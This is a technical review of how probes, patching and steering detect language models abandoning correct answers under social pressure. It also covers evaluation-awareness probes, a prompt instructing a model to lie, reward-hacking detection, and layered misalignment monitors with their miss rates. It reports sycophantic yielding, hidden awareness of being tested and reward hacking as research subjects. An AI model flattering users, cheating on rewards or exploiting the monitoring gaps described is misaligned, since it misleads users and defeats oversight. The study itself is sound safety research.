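Some prompts are harder or more ambiguous than others, and any competent model will represent that. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, measured how far such information can carry a probe. The experiment used 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question. A probe on its hidden states, read before it had generated anything, predicted which requests these were with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 at the best layer. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5.)

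Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had produced none of these replies, and the probe still reached 0.72. Using a model that had only processed the same prompts, it thus recovered about 60% of the large model's margin over chance (0.22 of 0.366). The remaining 0.146 may come from the large model's own tendency to ask, but part of it could reflect a more detailed reading of the prompt.

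A permutation test does not reveal this problem. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times, and from layer 16 onwards the real probe beat every probe trained on shuffled labels. But shuffling also breaks the link between a prompt's ambiguity and its label, so a probe that reads only ambiguity passes the test.

Word counts are an even simpler baseline. Ghosh and colleagues used early-layer probes to predict disagreement among a model's sampled answers, and on factual questions word counts often did as well as the probes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about well-known facts, word counts had an AUROC of 0.838 and the probe at its onset layer had 0.796. For the base version of the model on school arithmetic, the probe did better, with 0.708 against 0.495 for word counts. Only the arithmetic result is clear evidence that the probe uses something the network has computed.

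They also required the probe to stay within 0.10 of chance before the first layer, where the last position holds no information about the question. One combination of model and question set failed this check with a score of 0.634, and they dropped it.

Format can dominate a probe completely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real request. The standard approach trains them on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts. Devbunova did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts of matched length, then rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions. Paired training added these rewrites and some conversational test items to the training data. The table shows how often the probe at layer 24 classified each kind of prompt as a test:

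| Training | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User prompts | User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the layout of the prompts. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The success of paired training is less conclusive because its training and test prompts come from the same four sources, so the new probe may recognise those sources instead of a general difference between tests and real use.

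The same crossed design suits social pressure, using prompts with and without peer responses, and with and without an asserted wrong answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo's conditions nearly provide this, but their peers argue for either the target or the correct answer, and arguing for the correct answer adds support for it. Peers who discuss the question without favouring any option would be a more neutral comparison.

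Padding a single user's assertion to the length of the peer prompt changed yield only from 44% to 45.5% and the final probe's accuracy from 35.5% to 39.8%. Length therefore explains little of the difference from the standard peer condition, where yield was 75.75%.

Pooling several prompt formats can also create a shortcut. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a detector to predict, from the model's states under pressure, which questions would switch to the target. Its AUC at layer 13 was 0.821 with the standard condition alone and 0.925 with four conditions pooled. If these were the versions with strong arguments, the shares of questions that switched were 75.75%, 81%, 97.75% and 98%. A detector that recognised only the condition would then reach an AUC of about 0.75, even though it could not distinguish questions within a condition. Reporting the AUC within each condition would remove this shortcut.

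Other researchers match the classes before training a probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains probes to distinguish sentences in which a model first remarks on being tested from other sentences of similar length and format. It keeps all sentences from the same prompt together in either the training or the test data. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* controls for topic, the wording of the user's objection, the number of turns and total length, but reports that subtle differences between the classes probably remain.

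Comparing different answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this comparison to test whether hidden states predict a correct answer early in a model's reasoning. Across questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. The equivalent in the medical experiments by Joswin and colleagues would be to compare the hidden states for one question under a physician's hint that flipped the answer with those under a student's hint that did not.

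### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general way to measure this. They studied probes that identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the *control task*, they assigned every distinct word a random part of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then define

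selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probes read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large neural network can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. A non-linear probe like the one Joswin and colleagues added therefore doesn't automatically provide stronger evidence than a linear probe.

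Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. A small rise or fall in a probe's accuracy curve may have a similar cause.

The method needs adapting for exam questions, because if every question gets its own random letter, no probe can predict the letters of held-out questions, and control accuracy is about 25% for any probe. The random label has to belong to something that recurs in both the training and test data, such as the question's subject or the asserted letter.

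*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to token position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC lead of 0.284 in the Llama model and 0.263 in the Qwen model, so they were using more than the position.

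A control task with random labels tests only for memorisation, so high selectivity does not establish that the hidden states encode the property in question, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that they do. Devbunova's standard probe was reading the layout of the prompt, but it would probably have scored poorly on random labels and so looked highly selective.

Low selectivity is ambiguous as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out information through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. *Probing via Prompting* argues that hidden states may contain the information needed to predict the control task's random labels. Hidden states usually identify the word, which is all the control task requires of them, so a high control score can come from informative states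 as well as from a powerful probe.

### A checklist

A drop in probe accuracy under pressure is easier to interpret if the experiment meets these conditions:

1. The training and test states come from the same token position, and the readout gives the expected result in a condition where no wrong answer is asserted.
2. The correct option appears equally often under each letter, and some of the asserted answers are correct.
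3. The clean training questions include some that the model answers hesitantly or wrongly.
4. Neutral text of the same length and layout leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged.
5. The probe beats word counts, the model's own output probabilities and the same kind of probe trained on a much smaller model.
6. All versions of a question are on the same side of the split, and the probe clearly beats a control task whose random labels recur on both sides.

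## What interventions on the layers show

To test whether a model's output depends on what a probe or the logit lens finds, researchers change the hidden states, or the parts of the network that write to them, and measure how the output changes. These experiments locate the effect of pressure in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but some of the largest effects are the least informative.

### Copying clean states into the pressured run

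Kumarappan and Mujoo applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 400 questions in their standard condition. For each question, they copied the clean run's last-position state at one layer into the pressured run. Pressure had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764 on average, so a patch that fully reversed the effect would raise it by the same amount.

| Patched layer | Gain in the correct answer's probability | Share of the gap |
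|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | about 0.74 | 96.8% |

A patch at layer 12 has no effect because later layers still attend to the peers' responses earlier in the prompt, so the pressure affects the clean state again. The 95% confidence intervals for layers 12 and 14 don't overlap, so recovery starts fairly sharply. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, recovery rose over the same layers, levelled off by layer 19 or 20 and peaked at 99.5% of the gap.

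The researchers also replaced only what a single layer's attention or MLP adds to the residual stream. Substituting clean attention output raised the correct answer's probability by 0.230 at layer 14 and by 0.547 at layer 17. Substituting clean MLP output changed it by −0.017 and −0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. Attention has to be involved, since only attention can bring information from the peers' responses to the last position. The MLPs' lack of a measurable contribution is more surprising.

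At layer 16, patching in clean output from either part slightly lowered the correct answer's probability. The model did worse with the layer's clean output than with its pressured output, which suggests that under pressure layer 16 was counteracting the corruption. Kumarappan and Mujoo instead interpret the result as layer 16 reinforcing the corruption. The large gain from patching the whole state at layer 16 must come from what earlier layers had written.

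In a smaller experiment with 50 questions, both prompts contained three peer responses, which largely avoids the differences in length and layout between clean and pressured prompts. All three peers argued for the target in the first prompt, and one of them argued for the correct answer in the second. Copying states from the second prompt into the first at layers 14 to 18 raised the correct answer's probability from 0.176 to 0.599, which is 73% of the gain from a clean state. The reverse copy lowered it from 0.842 to 0.595, but made almost no difference at layers 10 to 12. The position of the window therefore doesn't depend on comparing a short prompt with a long one.

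### What a whole late state carries

The 96.8% recovery from layer 18 onwards reveals little by itself, although it looks like the strongest result. At the last layer, full recovery is guaranteed because the model computes its output from the last position's state alone. A few layers earlier, the clean state for the Kant question already contains a strong signal for D, so the patch inserts that answer directly and the remaining layers only need to preserve it.

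Kumarappan and Mujoo infer that all the corruption occurs by layer 18. The result shows only that the layers after 18 can't overturn a clean state. Those layers could still add to the target's lead in an ordinary pressured run, which reaches layer 18 with a different state.

Part of the rise between layers 14 and 18 may also occur because the correct answer emerges in the clean run, where probes begin to detect it at about the same depth. The layer where recovery starts is more informative than the level it reaches. At layer 14 the clean state contains little readable trace of D, yet copying it closes 38% of the gap, so the patch probably works there mainly by removing the peers' influence.

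Wang and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B at layer 32, its last, and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27, also near the end. In Llama, copying clean states into pressured runs reduced agreement with the user's wrong opinion by 36%, and copying pressured states into clean runs raised agreement to 47%. The researchers conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. But swapping the final state amounts to swapping the outputs, so the experiment would give the same result wherever in the network the change began.

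Joswin and colleagues describe their intervention as adding a vector, but it is also a whole-state patch. For each question q, they subtracted the clean state from the state under the physician's hint:

v_q = h_physician − h_clean

They then added v_q to the clean state at each model's onset layer. Because h_clean + v_q = h_physician, this inserts the complete pressured state, including any signal for the hinted letter. This addition reproduced 63 to 82% of the flips, depending on the model.

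On the remaining 18 to 37% of questions, patching in the pressured state at the onset layer was not enough to flip the answer. Either later layers in the original run drew further on the hint, or later layers in the patched run recovered the correct answer from the clean prompt. In either case, the answer was not yet fixed at the layer where the researchers locate the erasure.

When Joswin and colleagues added the mean of v_q over all questions, at most 7% of the answers flipped, no more than with a random vector. They conclude that the physician's influence is tied to the content of each question. A simpler explanation is that changes specific to a letter largely cancel in the mean, because the hint moves some questions from D to A and others from A to C. Researchers could test this by calculating a separate mean for each pair of correct and hinted letters. If the mean for D-to-A questions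 flipped the answers to new D-to-A questions, the vector would mainly encode a change of letter.

Joswin and colleagues also propose that authority has a subspace separate from knowledge. Their evidence is that the mean vectors were nearly perpendicular to a direction separating questions the model had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. But adding a mean vector hardly changed any answers, so its direction may have little to do with why the model flips.

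*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses better controls for patching. It compares each patch with one from a donor prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, and with a patch to randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. A similar control for the Kant question would take the clean state from a history question whose answer is also D. If that state restored D just as well at layer 20, the patch would have transferred only the letter, not anything specific to Kant.

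### Pressure acts before the lens detects it

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's standard condition, the logit-lens onset is layer 17, but patching at layer 16 closes 87% of the gap. Most of the change is therefore under way before the target overtakes the correct answer on the lens. Patching can detect a difference that the lens does not yet show as a letter, as long as later layers convert it into a different answer.

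Chen and colleagues ran a control on Llama-3.1-8B to separate the effect of pressure from the selection of a letter. Besides the clean prompt and the prompt with a user's wrong opinion, they used a third prompt with no opinion. In it, they swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one but left the text of the options in place. The model should then output a different letter, but here the new letter is correct.

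They copied clean states into the opinion run and into the swapped-letter run, and measured recovery at each layer as

recovery(ℓ) = (Δ_patched(ℓ) − Δ_changed) / (Δ_clean − Δ_changed)

Here Δ is the logit of the letter from the clean run minus the logit of the letter from the changed run. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference.

In the opinion run, recovery began to rise at around layer 12. In the swapped-letter run, it stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, which shows that the last position starts to carry the answer letter only at that point. A clean state from layer 14 therefore can't restore the correct answer by supplying its letter, so it must be removing the influence of the opinion. This is the clearest evidence that pressure acts before the model has selected a letter, which lens curves alone could not establish.

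Chen and colleagues' recovery starts about two layers earlier than Kumarappan and Mujoo's. The studies differ in the type of pressure, but also in how they measure recovery. Chen and colleagues use logits, while Kumarappan and Mujoo use probabilities, which barely change when one answer is far ahead. For example, if pressure changes D's logit lead over A from +4 to −4 and a patch brings it back to −3, the patch has recovered an eighth of the lost logit difference. But if A and D are the only options, D's probability rises only from 1.8% to 4.7%, about 3% of the way back to its clean value.

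Patching could also help explain why the lens onset under a single insistent user came 11 layers later on humanities questions than on calculation-heavy ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that patching within layers 14 to 18 achieved 90% of the full recovery on 50 science and mathematics questions. If patching the same layers worked as well on humanities questions, their later onset would not mean that the pressure acted later.

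### How suppression and substitution can both hold

Kumarappan and Mujoo used two more interventions to study how pressure changes the answer. The first relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For 50 questions, they clamped the 100 features at layer 19 that pressure changed most, fixing each at its average value on clean prompts.

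The second intervention uses a *difference-in-means direction*, the average pressured state minus the average clean state. The researchers subtracted four times this vector from the pressured states at layer 25. The table gives the changes in probability in percentage points. The last column follows from the other two if the four letters' probabilities sum to one.

| Intervention | Target answer | Correct answer | Other two wrong answers, each on average |
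|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp features that rose under pressure | −2.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Clamp features that fell under pressure | −15.6 | +1.8 | +6.9 |
| Clamp both | −21.9 | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Subtract the difference in means | −32.5 | +10.5 | +11.0 |

The clamping results are measured against a run that passed the state through the autoencoder without clamping anything. The pass through the autoencoder by itself lowered the target's probability by 9.4 points.

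Because the falling features had most of the effect, Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure suppresses the features behind clean reasoning and does not activate a dedicated mechanism for the wrong answer. This is compatible with the substitution that their frozen probes showed, as an invented example with four logits illustrates:

| State | Logits for D, A, B, C | D | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
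| Clean | 6, 1, 1, 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Pressured | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 10% | 71% | 10% |
| Pressured, extra support for A removed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pressured, support for D restored | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Pressure shifts the gap between D and A by seven points, with D losing five and A gaining two. Most of the change is suppression of D, yet the readout clearly favours A, the answer the peers had named. Without A's small gain, the four options would tie.

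The results look more like the third row than the fourth. The correct answer gained no more than the other two wrong answers, whereas restoring the features that support it should have helped it most. Kumarappan and Mujoo explain this as suppression followed by a choice among the remaining options.

Both interventions, however, rely on averages over questions. If the correct answers are balanced across the letters, the average clean state doesn't favour any letter. Moving a pressured state towards that average can remove something the pressured prompts have in common, but it can't add the information that the answer to the Kant question is D. The small gains for the correct answer are therefore weak evidence about whether D is still present. Clamping each feature to its clean value for the same question would avoid the averaging, but at layer 19 those values could themselves contain the answer.

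The tiny effect of the rising features is also only weak evidence against a separate signal for the target. A feature that represents the letter A would rise on some questions and fall on others, so a ranking by average change could miss it. There are also rising features that respond to statements that all three models agree, and such a signal could act at layers 14 to 17 and no longer matter at layer 19.

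Chen and colleagues found a signal for the user's asserted answer. When they patched attention heads one at a time, some heads before layer 17 had an effect in the opinion run but little in the swapped-letter run. Probes on the ten strongest of these *opinion heads* could decode the user's answer under pressure, but decoded the correct answer poorly with or without pressure. These heads introduce the user's answer rather than only weakening support for the correct one.

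They found a different mechanism when the user asked only "Are you sure?" and named no alternative. Another set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted a revised one. Whether pressure works mainly through suppression may therefore depend on whether the prompt names an answer. The peers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's prompts do name one, so those prompts may well produce a signal for the target answer that the averaged features missed.

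### Removing and replacing attention heads

Intervening on a single head changes much less of the state than patching the whole state, so the effects are easier to attribute. Disabling a small set of opinion heads in Llama removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and only slightly lowered accuracy on clean prompts. Chen and colleagues found the opinion signal spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the ten most influential early heads on the MMLU questions were also in the top ten on trivia questions without answer letters, so these eight do more than copy a letter.

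Halawi and colleagues had earlier identified heads in GPT-J that copy labels from false examples. They scored each head by how strongly it attends to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new case, and selected the top five using only a toy task. Zeroing these heads' outputs shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average across 14 other datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the selected heads directly promoted the wrong answer, raising the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five.

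As in the patching experiments, attention mattered more than the MLPs. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed all the attention heads after layer 16 in GPT-J, its accuracy with permuted labels rose from 37.4% to 47.6%. Zeroing the MLPs in those layers raised it only to 38.0%. Neither change helped GPT-NeoX. If a head's output is normally far from zero, zeroing it can create hidden states that the later layers never otherwise receive, so Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average instead.

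Some heads involved in sycophancy reduce it. When Pandey silenced such heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with mistaken users more often.

Campbell and colleagues copied attention-head outputs from an honest run of LLaMA-2-70b-chat into a run with instructions to lie, at layers 19 to 23 and the last 25 positions. This raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. By leaving out one head at a time on 50 statements, they found that only 46 heads had any effect. Patching just those 46 raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of scientific facts. Patching the same heads from the lying run into the honest run lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%.

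This result is stronger evidence than a late whole-state patch because layers before 40 contributed little or nothing directly to the model's choice between "True" and "False", so the patch at layers 19 to 23 must work through later layers. Patching the 46 heads also worked on other topics and with another prompt, though unevenly. With the original lying prompt, accuracy on five other topics rose to between 40% and 72%, and with the other prompt it reached 89% to 99% across all six topics.

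The number of patched positions made a large difference:

| Positions patched with the 46 heads | Accuracy on scientific facts |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last position only | 8.8% |
| Last 5 or last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

The instruction to lie comes before the statement, so it can influence every position that follows. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's standard prompt, the pressure comes after the question, and patching the last position is nearly enough. An experiment limited to the last position could miss much of the process when the prompt opens with the pressure, as Wang and colleagues' prompts do.

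### Accurate probes that steer poorly

Steering pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates its answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used it to test whether the directions found by accurate probes also control behaviour. After a correct first answer, a user objected and asked whether the model was sure. The researchers trained probes to distinguish cases where the model then gave a wrong answer from cases where it kept the right one, and steered with

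h_steered = h + α · σ · w / ‖w‖

where w is the probe's direction, α sets the strength of the push and σ scales it. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct first answer:

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
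| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |

In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate at layer 15, but steering the residual stream did not reduce the rate at all. In Llama, steering the residual stream appeared to help, but random directions in the other components helped about as much. Only steering the attention heads clearly beat the random controls in both models.

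The residual stream still matters, because the heads influence later layers by writing to it. The failure is specific to the direction the probe learned, which can separate the two outcomes almost perfectly even if later layers don't use it. Steering the attention heads also worked less well on MMLU questions. It reduced the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama, where a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful did equally well.

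## Using these readouts to detect a change of answer in practice

A frozen probe's accuracy is measured on a set of questions with known answers, but someone checking a single reply usually has no answer key. On the pressured Kant prompt, for example, the final-layer probe gives A a probability of 81%. Without knowing that D is right, nobody could tell this output from a correct reading of a question whose answer is A. A detector therefore needs something other than the answer key to compare the reading with.

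### Comparing two versions of the prompt

The natural baseline is the readout for the clean prompt, which contains only the question. If that readout is D and the readout for the full prompt is A, the added text has changed the internal answer, regardless of which letter is correct.

For multiple-choice questions, this takes little compute. If the pressure comes after the question, the model can reuse its hidden states for the question and process only the few tokens that end the clean prompt. If the pressure comes first, the model has to process the whole question again.

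This comparison hardly needs a probe, because running the clean prompt also gives the model's output, and comparing the two output letters catches every flip by definition. A probe is worth using only if it adds something, such as a warning before the model answers or a reading when the answer is not a single letter.

A model can also change a wrong answer to the right one. The models that Joswin and colleagues tested answered only about 60% of the medical questions correctly on clean prompts, so a physician who named the right option could have corrected many of the wrong answers. The comparison would flag those corrections along with the flips to a wrong answer.

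Many conversations have no clean version that leaves out the user's pressure. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and then insists on a particular drug, a monitor has to remove the insistence but keep the allergy. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, used five-turn conversations in which the pressure built up. In one, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko could replace the whole conversation with a neutral question because the question came from a science exam and made sense by itself. A question about the user's own contract or code often needs the rest of the conversation to make sense.

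A monitor could instead compare readings from successive turns, although the readings of truth probes can reverse over a conversation. The other option is a detector that works from the full prompt alone.

### Predicting a flip before the onset layer

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a detector of this kind, a linear classifier that predicts switches to the target answer. Its pooled version covers four conditions: named peers, unnamed peers, peer responses in the model's own earlier turns, and peer responses as tool output.

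The pooled detector had an AUC of 0.854 at layer 8 and 0.925 at layer 13. An AUC of 0.925 means it ranked a random case that switched above a random case that didn't 92.5% of the time. The logit-lens onset in these conditions came later, at layer 16 or 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that a probe can detect manipulation before the model has committed to the wrong answer. A detector trained only on the standard condition had lower AUCs of 0.692 at layer 10 and 0.821 at layer 13.

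The layer-8 result probably does not reflect a change of answer already under way at the last position. In the standard condition, replacing that position's state with a clean one at layers 10 to 12 did not restore the correct answer, so the flip does not depend on what the state contains at those layers. The detector could still pick up something that predicts the flip, such as the type of prompt, which alone could give an AUC of about 0.75.

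Prompts also differ within the standard condition. On 136 of the 400 questions, at least one peer had accidentally argued for the correct answer. The model yielded on 75.75% of all 400 questions and 85.23% of the other 264, which implies about 57% of those 136. A detector based only on whether the prompt contained such an argument would have an AUC of about 0.67, close to the 0.692 at layer 10 but well below the 0.821 at layer 13. The layer 13 AUC is better evidence that the detector predicts flips than the higher pooled figure, because every prompt in this condition applies the same kind of pressure.

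The cross-validation may have inflated the pooled figure further. Each split had the same proportions of the two classes, but Kumarappan and Mujoo do not say that all four versions of a question were kept in the same split. A model that resists one kind of pressure on a question may well resist another kind on the same question, so the detector could have scored higher by recognising questions from its training data.

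The test data also contained very few cases without a switch. If the pooled prompts had strong arguments, about 88% of the cases switched, so an alarm on every prompt would have been right about 88% of the time. The training and test data contained only pressured prompts, so the detector's AUC does not measure false alarms in ordinary conversations.

Prompts that apply pressure without causing a flip would separate the two explanations, and Kumarappan and Mujoo already have suitable ones. Telling the model to be sceptical of claims about other models' answers cut yield from 75.75% to 10.75% with the peer responses unchanged. Having one of the three peers argue for the correct answer cut it to 5.25%. In both cases, a detector of pressure would still give high scores, while a detector of coming flips would give much lower ones.

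### When the answer takes many tokens to form

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the last position of the prompt leads into the first sentence of that reasoning. The answer may change several times before the end, and a flip can happen at some point in the text as well as at some layer.

Comparing clean and pressured responses takes more compute when the model has to generate a full response to each prompt, and the result is less certain because sampling makes responses vary. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the pressure has no effect, one clean response and one pressured response will still differ in correctness 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Duszenko therefore asked each neutral question ten times and kept those that the model answered correctly more than half the time. A question with six correct answers out of ten passes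 this filter, so some answers that agree with the user could be ordinary errors.

To find where a response goes wrong, Duszenko cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times. The importance of sentence k is

importance(k) = accuracy when continuing from just before sentence k − accuracy when continuing from just after it

A *sycophantic anchor* is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5, meaning it lowers the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points or more. A sentence that raises the chance by as much is a correct anchor. This measurement is causal but takes far too much compute for routine use, since a response with 30 sentences needs about 600 completions.

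Duszenko also measured a cheaper quantity at the end of each sentence, by appending "the answer is:" and comparing the probabilities of the options:

log ratio = log(P(correct) / P(user's suggestion))

In the tsunami conversation, the log ratio fell from +5.4 to −2.4 at the fifth sentence, where the model brought up the destroyed village. If the logarithms are natural, the odds went from about 220:1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11:1 against it. This drop marks where in the text the answer changed, much as an onset layer marks where in the network it changes.

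Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors across 509 conversations with one Llama-based model, 101 of which ended in agreement with the user. Strong anchors appeared in 87% of the sycophantic responses and 13% of the correct ones, so the anchors come from about 141 conversations, with an average of more than ten in each. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points more than twice without recovering in between. If the anchors follow the stated definition, most of them cannot have settled the answer permanently, although Duszenko describes them as sentences that commit the model.

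The probes read the hidden state at the last token of a sentence. This table gives the results for four models. The percentages are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50%. R² is the share of the variation in the log ratio that a small neural network could predict from the hidden state.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe, anchors of 0.2 or more | Word counts, anchors of 0.2 or more | R² for the log ratio |
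|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 55.1% | 91.9% | 76.7% | 0.74 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 75.9% | 0.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 63.2% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 68.3% | 75.2% | 72.3% | 0.48 |

For a practical detector, the most important comparison is with word counts, which anyone who can read the reasoning can use. At the looser threshold, the probe has a large advantage only in the Llama model. It roughly ties with word counts in the two Qwen models and loses by 8.7 points in Falcon. With anchors of at least 0.5, the probe leads by 5.1 and 3.1 points in the Qwen models. Duszenko rules out vocabulary as a confound because the word "user" alone predicted little, but that tests only one word.

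Even the advantage in Llama needs checking. Each conversation has so many anchors that random splits would put sentences from the same conversation in both the training and the test data. A probe could then succeed partly by recognising the conversation. Duszenko mentions balancing the classes across the splits but not keeping each conversation within one split.

Duszenko suggests that in Falcon, which combines attention with a second kind of memory, the signal sits in the part that the probes did not read. This is based on probes at layers 21, 27 and 34 scoring exactly 50%, although the 79.3% in the table also comes from layer 34. A failed fit could also explain the 50% scores, because a probe that puts every sentence in the same class gets exactly that score.

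Duszenko also concludes that the prompt does not determine whether the model gives in, because probes at the prompt's last token scored only 55 to 68%. But 68% is a real signal, and a weak probe can't show that the outcome was undetermined. The 20 completions generated from the start of the reasoning would test this directly. If nearly all of them agreed with the user, the prompt determined the outcome.

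Predicting the log ratio is closer to what a monitor needs. It works on a single response and, once the network has been trained, can be used without the correct answer or a clean prompt. But it only estimates the balance between two options. Since the monitor has the user's suggested answer, it could instead append "the answer is:" and read that option's probability directly, using a few extra tokens per sentence. Neither method works without changes on open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of options.

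### Monitors that AI developers run

Developers already use probes on hidden states, mostly to detect misuse and unwanted behaviour. The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up, reports that a probe adds almost none because the model computes the hidden states anyway, whereas a separate monitor of similar ability can double the computation needed to run the model. It also reports that combining a probe with a separate monitor can reduce both computation and errors.

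OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. If later layers examine only what the probes flag, they can remove false alarms but can't recover cases the probes missed. If a probe catches 80% of cases and a reviewer confirms 90% of those, together they catch 72%.

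Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect *reward hacking* (earning reward by cheating on the task) while it is happening. Success on reward hacking doesn't show that a probe would detect a change of answer, because a model that defers to a mistaken user may break no rule and take no suspicious action.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to such monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models' written reasoning may become less useful for finding problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Less written reasoning would also weaken the word-count baseline that did well against Duszenko's probes.

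In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. Such descriptions could cover free-text answers, for which a four-way probe has no labels. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

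Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect hidden states directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

A monitor in production also needs a cut-off for raising an alarm, which an AUC does not supply. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report a result at a fixed cut-off. Their monitor uses a short instruction after each response to have Claude assess the safety of the conversation, rather than using a probe. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

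Suppose a flip detector had the same rates and one reply in 1,000 involved a flip. Among 100,000 replies, it would catch 78 of the 100 flips and raise 999 false alarms, so about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. That would be tolerable for multiple-choice questions, because the monitor could run the clean prompt after each alarm and compare the answers. In a conversation with no clean version, someone would have to work out the right answer after each alarm.
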